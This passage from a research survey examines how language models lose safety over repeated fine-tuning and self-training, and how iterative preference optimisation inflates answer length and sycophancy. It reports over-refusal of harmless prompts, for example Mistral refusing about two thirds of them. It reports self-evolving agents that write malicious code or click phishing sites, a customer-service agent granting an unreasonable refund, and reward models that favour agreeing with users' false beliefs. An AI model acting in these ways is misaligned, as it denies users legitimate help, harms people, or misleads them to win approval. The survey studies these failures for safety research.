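Replaying safe answers made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. Llama already refused most of OR-Bench-Hard, so the increase in its refusals is easier to see on XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts. Its refusal rate there rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with replayed safe answers alone and to 10.5% when replay was combined with logit matching, but barely changed with logit matching alone, at 4.5%.

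Logit matching did little harm to Mistral because the model's rates of over-refusal and of answering harmful requests both stayed close to their original levels. The method's safety depends on the model it copies. When Alssum and colleagues copied a model they had just trained for safety, attack success after the mathematics round was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, logit matching still held attack success to 2.3%, but over-refusal was 14.4%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

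Using both kinds of replay nearly removed the effect of task order. Across all six orders, the final attack success rate was between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so performance worsened almost only on harmless requests that looked risky.

Changing the mixture of stored examples can reduce over-refusal, but attacks may succeed more often. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried an equal split of harmful and harmless prompts on Mistral in two orders. Compared with the original 70:30 mixture, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Even with the equal split, Mistral refused about half of these harmless prompts, compared with 13.0% originally.

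Repairing the model after training involves a similar trade-off. SafeLoRA projects a finished adapter's updates onto weight changes associated with safety training. On Llama, it lowered average attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting slightly raised Mistral's attack success. A stricter setting returned Mistral to about its original rate in the one task order tested, so the setting has to suit the model.

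### Why the refusal direction was a poor guide

It would be useful to detect a loss of safety from inside a model, without testing hundreds of harmful requests after every round. One candidate is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers record a model's internal state at a chosen layer while it reads harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

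Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models that removing this direction from the internal states nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it caused them. If refusals depend on this direction, a safe update should presumably leave it unchanged.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) supports that guess with an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model trained on ten harmful examples, its internal states matched the original refusal directions less and less, and attack success rose. The paper argues that preserving this match during fine-tuning should preserve refusals.

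Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a model's refusal direction can change just as much when the model becomes safer. They compared each final model's refusal direction with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After task-only training, Mistral had a similarity of 0.737 and complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. After training that replayed safe answers, it had a similarity of 0.718 and complied with 1.0%. Logit matching kept the direction nearly unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests.

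A preserved refusal direction doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. Mistral trained with both kinds of replay had a similarity of 0.960 and an attack success rate of 7.1%. These two models had nearly the same refusal direction but very different safety behaviour. In these experiments, similarity roughly measures how far the representation has moved but is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

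A second test asked whether the models still relied on the direction at all. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted each trained model's own refusal direction, scaled it to length one and removed it from every internal state x:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

This eliminated 69% of the refusals in the original Llama and 71% after logit matching, but only 6% after the model was trained on safe answers. In that model, the direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but refusals hardly depended on it. They may have depended on another direction or layer, but the experiment didn't test for either. It used one layer per model and 60 prompts, so it can't show how the new refusals work.

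These results are compatible with the experiment in *RefusalGuard*. Harmful training can damage both the refusal direction and safety, and protecting the direction may help. But the direction is an unreliable measure of safety after several rounds of training, especially if some rounds included new safety examples.

### Medical, legal and code training

Guo and colleagues claim that safety losses compound over successive domains. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples and three passes for each domain. They later added rounds on finance and science. The table shows their safety score after ordinary fine-tuning and after their method, SafeAnchor.

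| Training | Original | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, safety fell by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points in the first three rounds. Guo and colleagues treat this acceleration as confirmation of compounding, but legal and code training could be more harmful than medical training. Giving the original model the same legal or code round would help distinguish these explanations, but that comparison is missing.

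They tried all six orders of the first three domains but reported only the final scores, which ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. If medical, legal and code training always lowered the score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points, regardless of order, every order would end at 43.6, close to the actual average of 42.7. The final scores would also be similar if later rounds did more damage, as long as this affected all three domains about equally. The damage clearly accumulates, but these data can't separate compounding from differences between domains.

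Safety fell by 10.9 and 7.8 points in the last two rounds. Guo and colleagues attribute this slowdown to a floor, because the model still refuses some requests. The order of the tasks was fixed here too, so finance and science may just have reduced safety less than the earlier tasks.

The score's exact meaning is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues define it as the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a measure of freedom from bias. Under that definition, losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33.3 points, but it fell by 47.8 in three rounds, so truthfulness and bias must have got much worse too. However, an appendix gives the same starting value, 91.4, as the model's refusal rate. The size of the score therefore shouldn't be compared with the attack success rates from the other experiments.

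SafeAnchor tries to keep each round of training away from the weights that matter for safety. It uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions in the adapter's weights most affect the model's responses to them. If the columns of V are those directions and g is the gradient from the new task, training uses

$$\tilde g=g-VV^{\top}g.$$

The basic version removes the whole part of the update that lies along the safety directions. SafeAnchor relaxes this restriction in layers that matter less for safety, because the basic version lowered the task score from 62.7 to 58.3. It also penalises KL divergence from the previous round's model on the safety examples. After each round it measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, and if the rate falls more than 5% below its starting value, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples.

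With all these parts, the model lost about two points per round, with no sign that the loss was accelerating, and its task score after the first three domains was 61.4. The remaining loss may be partly due to the KL penalty's reference, which moves forward every round. Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA. Guo and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so it is unknown whether SafeAnchor avoids the over-refusal that came with replaying safe answers.

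### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

A developer may not have suitable safety examples to replay. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find and leave out the harmless examples that do the most damage to safety. They sorted Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, by the size of the gradient each example produced. Then they trained copies of the same model on 3,000 examples from different parts of the ranking.

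Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with an attack success rate of 2.1%. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after training on a random selection, and to 5.8% after training on examples near the middle when ranked by gradient size. The pattern was the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

The most harmful fifth had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. Many were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a mismatch in format, because chat models normally write longer answers. The finding also fits the idea that safety depends mainly on the opening tokens, since these make up most of a very short answer.

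They then trained three models on a sequence of four tasks: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method kept only the middle fifth of each batch. The table gives attack success averaged over the checkpoints in the sequence.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
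| Middle fifth by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| All examples with a KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The random selection shows that training on fewer examples explains part of the improvement, but on the two Qwen models most of it came from which examples were chosen. Capping the size of each gradient helped much less, lowering the rate on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. This suggests that the content of an update matters as well as its size.

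Bach and colleagues' KL penalty did almost nothing here, while matching the original model's logits worked well for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. A likely reason is that the KL penalty compared the models without any safety data, whereas the logit matching compared them on prompts chosen to test refusals. A model can stay close to its predecessor on mathematics and still answer harmful requests differently, so a penalty has to be computed on text that involves the behaviour it is meant to protect.

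Selecting examples by gradient takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the results vary with the order of the tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the middle fifth of examples gave an average attack success rate of 18.3% in the main order but 1.0% and 0.8% in two others. The published rates are averages over the whole sequence, so they don't show whether later rounds became more or less harmful. Bach and colleagues also didn't report over-refusal.

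### Models that train on their own tasks

In all these experiments, people chose the training data and could inspect it beforehand, which is harder when a model generates its own data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. A Python program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and problems that are suitable for learning. The data contain no harmful requests or answers written by people.

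Shao and colleagues first tested finished Absolute-Zero models built from four versions of Qwen2.5, two general and two specialised in code, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. All four gave fewer safe answers than the models they started from. The researchers then ran the method themselves on the general and code versions of the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 training steps, testing them on 400 HarmBench requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell steadily during training.

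This is evidence that harm can accumulate without harmful data or a change of task. It doesn't show compounding, because nobody applied the later steps to the original model for comparison. The 200 steps also form one continuous run, so they count as a single round here. Shao and colleagues smoothed the trend line, which makes the general direction easier to see but can hide sudden drops and recoveries.

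Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers protected general skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The decline in safe answers in Shao and colleagues' study suggests that this protection doesn't automatically extend to safety. However, Shao and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, so reinforcement learning may still have done less damage than supervised fine-tuning would have.

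A round of safety training after self-training recovered only part of the loss. For the general 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. On a test of 400 requests, that would be 13 more safe answers. Zheng and colleagues had restored refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat with only ten examples, so how hard the damage is to repair seems to depend on the model and on what caused it. The Qwen models were base models, which may have had much less safety training to recover.

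The same problem appeared in models that act on a computer. AgentGen, which trains a model on planning tasks in environments invented by a language model, made a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model less safe on a test for agents. SEAgent, which creates new computer tasks based on a model's recent failures, made another model less safe in most of the risk categories tested. After self-training, that model carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

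Training on self-made data may not always have this result. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that agents keep some of their safety training through a later round aimed at helpfulness. Training on self-made data and training for helpfulness differ in their data and rewards, so the outcome of one is a poor guide to the outcome of the other.

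An agent's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, a memory of strategies distilled from three rounds of earlier work. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. In a simulated customer service job, another agent's safety was stable for about 50 interactions but collapsed by the sixtieth, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Checking such agents only after each round of training would miss both changes.

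## Response length under repeated preference optimisation

People and reward models often favour the longer of two answers, so preference training can teach a model to write more without writing better, and further rounds can strengthen this tendency. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model with seven billion parameters for three rounds of DPO, and its average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600. When they penalised length, the answers stayed near 2,000 characters.

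### Three rounds with one reward model

Liu and colleagues started from OpenChat-3.5, a chat model based on Mistral-7B. In the first round, they trained it on pairs of answers from Nectar, an existing dataset. In the second and third rounds, the latest model generated two answers to each prompt, and the one that a reward model scored higher became the preferred answer. The latest model also served as the reference policy for the next round of DPO. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so changes to it can't explain the growth in response length.

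They tested each version on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Preview. The judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
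|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Round 3, without penalty | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 Preview | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Liu and colleagues don't state the unit of length for this test, but it must be characters, because *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same average for GPT-4 Omni, 1,873, in characters. Some of the unpenalised model's answers hit the generation limit, so 5,600 is probably too low.

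The paper's text also gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but the results table gives 45.5%. The raw win rate is 12.1 points higher than the table's figure, so the 12% is probably this gap, reported by mistake. The unpenalised model was therefore much better than the original on this test, though worse than the penalised one after controlling for length.

On other tests, the extra length didn't help. The unpenalised model scored 6.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, compared with 6.59 for the original model and 7.02 for the penalised one. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, the unpenalised model won 18.1% of comparisons after three rounds, while a model trained with one round of DPO won 22.1%. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, the unpenalised model gave a full explanation and a summary, then started again with a "step-by-step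 breakdown" and a second summary.

Response length grew by a factor of 1.5 in the first round and by an average factor of about 1.65 per round over the next two. The growth clearly sped up when measured in characters, but the proportional increase was nearly steady. The first round also used answers from a different source, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that earlier rounds made later ones more harmful.

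### How the length penalty works

Liu and colleagues used a penalty that Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had derived in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The bars denote length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The margin m measures how much further training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. At the start of a round, m is zero.

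The size of each pair's update is proportional to a weight, equal to one minus σ. Without a length penalty, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02, so if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term is 2 and the starting weight falls to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight rises to 0.88. The model still learns from pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, but much less than from pairs in which it is shorter.

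The penalised model got worse at mathematics. Its GSM8K score rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% in the next two. The drop came when Liu and colleagues introduced the penalty, but they also switched to self-written answers in that round, so either change could have caused it. They don't report the unpenalised model's score on this test.

GPT-4 judged the test answers and also produced the rankings used to train the reward model, so part of the improvement in win rates may reflect GPT-4's particular preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgement.

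### Why a moving reference lets a trait keep growing

DPO is supposed to keep a model close to its reference policy, but here the reference moved after every round. An idealised calculation shows the consequence. Suppose that each round reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and that the reward r never changes. Each new policy is then the previous one, reweighted by the reward and rescaled:

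$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting the same expression for π_{k−1}, and so on back to the original model π_0, gives

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

K rounds at a given β have the same result as one round at β/K, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 take the model as far as one round at β = 0.01. As Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, only a fixed reference keeps the policy near the original model.

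For example, suppose a model gives long answers 10% of the time, and the reward for a long answer is β ln 2 higher than for a short one. Each round with a moving reference then doubles the odds of a long answer, from 1:9 to 2:9, then 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Round | Previous model as reference | Equal blend of original and previous | Original model as reference |
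|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 64% | 29% | 18% |

With the original model as reference, the optimum stays at 18% however many rounds follow, even if training always resumes from the latest weights. The blend is a special case of a method in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), which replaces the reference with

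$$\pi_0^{\,w}\,\pi_k^{\,1-w},$$

where w is the weight on the original model. Under the same idealisation, the logarithm of the odds can rise by at most 1/w times the first round's increase. With w at 0.5 the limit is two doublings, or 31%. With w at 0.1 it is ten doublings, or 99%, so a weak anchor gives little protection in the long run.

With a moving reference, the share of long answers rises by 8 percentage points in the first round, then by 13, 16 and 17 in the next three. The effect compounds by this measure, since the fourth round adds about twice as much as the first. On the log-odds scale, each round adds the same 0.69, so the effect accumulates without compounding.

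The KL divergences of the four rounds add up to only 0.19, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 0.86.

Average length has no upper limit, unlike a share, so it can grow even faster. Suppose a model is equally likely to stop after every token, with an average length of 300 tokens, and each extra token adds 0.001β to the reward. Reweighting then lowers the chance of stopping by about the same amount each round. The average rises to 428 tokens after one round, 747 after two and about 2,950 after three. In the fourth round, the formula no longer gives a finite average. The proportional increase also grows with each round, so the same reward increases length by 43% in the first round and almost fourfold in the third.

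Real training departs from this idealisation. Liu and colleagues trained for one pass per round, which may not have reached the optimum, and their DPO data recorded only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A real reward model may also stop favouring length once answers become extremely long. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated updates for tasks with checkable answers and find that rounds which stop short of the optimum add their own errors. The formula therefore explains how a trait can keep growing, but it can't predict the length of a particular model's answers.

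### Experiments with repeated rounds

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) provides evidence that training in repeated rounds increases bias towards formats such as lists and emojis, even when the amount of feedback stays the same. It compares ordinary DPO with iterative DPO on Llama-3-8B, using the same number of reward-model queries for each. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, the iterative model was about as biased as the ordinary model was after all 60,000, and further rounds made it more biased. Later rounds used fresh answers from the latest model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model.

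Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen3-4B a weak personality trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained it with DPO to prefer the latest model's answers to the original's. When each round used the latest model as both the starting point and the reference, the optimism grew in most settings and became extreme in some runs. When each round used the original model for both, the trait mostly stayed level. This matches the calculation, but Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so either could explain the difference.

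The models' sentences also got much shorter, and by the fourth round some models had begun to write in strings of brief, repetitive statements. Repeated DPO therefore doesn't necessarily lengthen text. The traits it amplifies depend on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

### Why DPO favours length outside its training data

A single round of DPO can make a model's answers much longer than those in its training data, even when the preferred answers there are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, one of conversations and one of summaries. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Models trained with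 a smaller β wrote longer answers, as the calculation above suggests.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised an answer's probability. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote itself. This is probably because the training data constrain the reward only for answers similar to those they contain. If every training summary is around 35 tokens long, nothing in the training penalises one of 80 tokens, so the model can extrapolate a slight association between length and preference much too far.

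On the conversation data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Further training increased length and KL divergence without improving the win rate. With a length penalty, the win rate kept rising for two passes, and the final answers were about half as long as without the penalty. This suggests that learning to write longer answers had kept the model from making subtler improvements, though GPT-4 again judged the answers.

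KL was only weakly related to length, so measuring KL alone would have missed much of the change in length. Some penalised models moved further from the reference than unpenalised models with answers of the same length, and also had higher win rates. A tighter KL limit could therefore have suppressed useful changes along with the verbosity.

DPO's loss may favour longer answers even when the preference data don't. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that the loss depends on length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same change per token has a larger effect in a longer answer. A change of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens and to 2 over 200. The proposed remedy is to calculate the loss from a sample of the tokens.

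A further round can then build the bias into the training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model scores its new answers with its implicit reward, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the next training pair. If that reward favours length, the preferred answers will tend to be long, and training on them will make the next answers longer still. To prevent this, the method subtracts a length term from the implicit reward before choosing the pair.

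### Models that judge their own answers

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models (2024), the model judges its own answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them using a second prompt. The resulting preferences train the next version by DPO. The judge therefore changes with each version, and a bias in one version's scores can affect both how the next version answers and how it scores. Shen and colleagues cite this work among earlier reports that repeated rounds worsen the length problem.

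*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. With a moving reference and an exact optimum, each round would give

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If β is 1 and there are only two possible answers, each round squares their odds. An answer that starts at 60% probability would rise to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, while one that starts at 10% would fall to about 1% in a single round. The log-odds double each round because the model's current preference becomes the next reward. This process strengthens whatever is already likely, and a long text usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so it would tend to favour shorter answers. Length growth in practice probably comes from how a prompted judge scores answers, which this simplified reward leaves out.

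A later method, meta-rewarding, also trains the model to judge better and counters the judge's preference for long answers. In Shen and colleagues' comparison of models based on Llama-3-8B, the self-rewarding model's answers averaged 1,967 characters and the meta-rewarding model's 2,003, so self-judgement doesn't always lead to extreme length. The comparison doesn't report answer lengths before training, so we can't tell how much either method changed them.

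### Weighting pairs by agreement

Shen and colleagues suspect that answers grow longer because self-written answers are so similar. In a single round of DPO on Mistral-7B, replacing other models' answers with the model's own raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The same reward model ranked the answers in both cases. The model's own two answers to a prompt were much more alike, and it assigned them almost equal probabilities. They think that training a model to prefer one of two near-identical answers produces excessively large updates, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

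Splitting the training into more rounds improved the results further but worsened the length problem. Their remedy gives more weight to pairs on which the reference policy and the reward model agree. Let s_θ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and s_ref the same difference under the reference. Ordinary DPO uses s_θ − s_ref, and the new loss is

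$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s_\theta-(1+\gamma)s_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big),\qquad\gamma>0.$$

At the start of a round the two differences are equal, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If βγ is 0.1 and the preferred answer's log-probability under the reference model is 10 higher than the rejected answer's, the new weight is 0.73. If it is 10 lower, the weight is 0.27. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so the new weighting also tends to reduce the influence of pairs in which the longer answer won. Shen and colleagues add a second term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers, because without it the probabilities of both answers fell during training.

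At equal lengths, the combined method, AIPO, outperformed ordinary iterative DPO. On Llama-3-8B, AIPO produced shorter answers than SPPO, another iterative method (1,977 characters against 2,066), and had a higher length-controlled win rate (46.2% against 38.8%). But on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, its answers were longer than SPPO's. AIPO improves the trade-off between length and quality but doesn't guarantee short answers. Shen and colleagues also found that stronger starting models generally had less of a length problem under ordinary iterative DPO.

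### How general the growth is

Later studies suggest that the size of the length problem and the benefit of a penalty both vary widely. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), iterative DPO produced answers averaging 1,709 in length. Subtracting a length term from the reward lowered this only to 1,689, and Park and colleagues' penalty, with α at 0.01, lowered it to 1,613. Even without a penalty, the answers were far shorter than those of Liu and colleagues' unpenalised model, so the penalties had less excess length to remove.

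*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples where DPO with an ordinary reward model made answers by Gemma 2 and Llama 3 longer and added bold text and paragraph breaks. When the researchers adjusted the reward model's internal activity, all three increased much less. The cause can therefore lie in the reward model as well as in DPO, though these are individual examples, not averages.

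DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), one round reduced a fine-tuned model's average answer on Arena-Hard from 1,254 to 921 tokens, while its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. For an already instruction-tuned model, the average fell from 580 to 533 tokens and the win rate rose from 37.6% to 54.0%. Preference training can make a model less wordy if it starts out writing too much and the preferred answers are concise.

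### When longer answers are better

A longer answer can be better because it contains necessary detail or gives a model room to work through a problem. On mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure whether the extra text helps. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) compares six ways of training reasoning models. On tasks outside the training set, the method that lengthened answers the most, by 60%, also raised accuracy the most, by 4.2 points. The two methods that shortened answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

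Length alone doesn't produce the gain. In the same study's comparison of answers written during exploration, before the models were updated, one method produced 27% more text than ordinary sampling and gained 2.9 points, while another produced 17% more and gained 4.9. In *IterSynth* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, average output grew from about 1,425 tokens to between 1,560 and 1,580 by the 45th training step, then levelled off while accuracy kept rising. The researchers conclude that the later improvement came from better rather than longer text.

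Reasoning training can lengthen or shorten answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer solutions as it learned to solve harder problems, but in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median length of answers by Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training. Developers therefore can't assume that longer answers are a sign of harmful drift or that shorter ones are an improvement.

The right length also depends on the request, which a penalty on every token does not account for. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, trained a model for more than 200 applications within one company. Their reinforcement learning penalty compared each answer's length with that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, and they also increased the KL penalty. On a public set of difficult Russian requests, the average answer shrank from 1,332 to 1,261 tokens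 while the score rose from 92.5 to 95.3. On the company's own requests, the average answer grew from 259 to 286 tokens and the score rose from 66.0 to 70.7. When they added the company's preference data to the reward model's training, answers to the company's requests averaged 362 tokens but scored only 68.6. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that this reward model had learned superficial stylistic biases from that data.

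## Sycophancy under preference training

Preference training can also reward sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and optimisation then makes them more common.

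### When optimisation increases agreement

The last step is the easiest to state exactly. Suppose a prompt x implies a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. As in the calculation for response length, the ideal policy reweights each response by e^{r/β}. Shapira and colleagues proved that the share of agreeing responses then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

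where π_0 is the starting model. (The β in their paper is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The denominator is always positive, so the covariance decides the direction. Agreement grows if the agreeing responses that the starting model writes have a higher average e^{r/β} than its other responses.

Let p be the starting share of agreeing responses, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^{r/β} over agreeing and other responses. The change is then

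$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)}{\beta},$$

where the approximation holds for weak optimisation, meaning a large β. In that case only the mean rewards of the two groups, r̄₁ and r̄₀, determine the direction.

Because of the factor p(1−p), a model that is already certain shifts little. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agrees half the time moves to 67%, while one that agrees 1% of the time moves only to 2%. But the odds of agreeing double in both cases, so the shift may not stay small over repeated rounds. With a moving reference and an unchanged reward, the model that started at 1% would agree 24% of the time after five rounds and 56% after seven.

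Strong optimisation can also turn a rise in agreement into a fall, because e^{r/β} gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Agreement has the higher mean reward, so it rises slightly at β = 10, but at β = 1 the high-reward corrections get enough weight to make agreement fall. With a moving reference at β = 10, the first round would be a poor guide to later ones, because agreement would rise for two rounds, then fall, and be below its starting level after the fourth.

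### From raters to rewards

Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, though not strongly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

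A reward model usually treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that people will prefer the first. If raters' choices fit this assumption exactly, the mean reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the remaining tenth win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of the time overall, but its mean reward is 0.16 lower because the answers that almost always lose get very low scores. If the choices don't fit the assumption, the gap can favor corrections when raters lean toward agreement, or the reverse, unless that lean is large compared with the reward model's errors.

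Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone with a misconception may favour answers that share it.

### How often rewards favoured agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, a set of algebra problems. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user objected to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

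The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an answer. Style may explain some of these higher scores, because the instruction to support the user also produces a more encouraging tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts had no false belief to endorse, such as one in which the user guesses the model's favourite colour.

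The researchers next tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. They sampled N responses from a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3, and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but the same reward model had sorted the prompts and chosen the responses, so the design partly guaranteed the result. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one, but this compares only one pair of models, and other effects of the training could explain the difference.

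### A penalty on agreement

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

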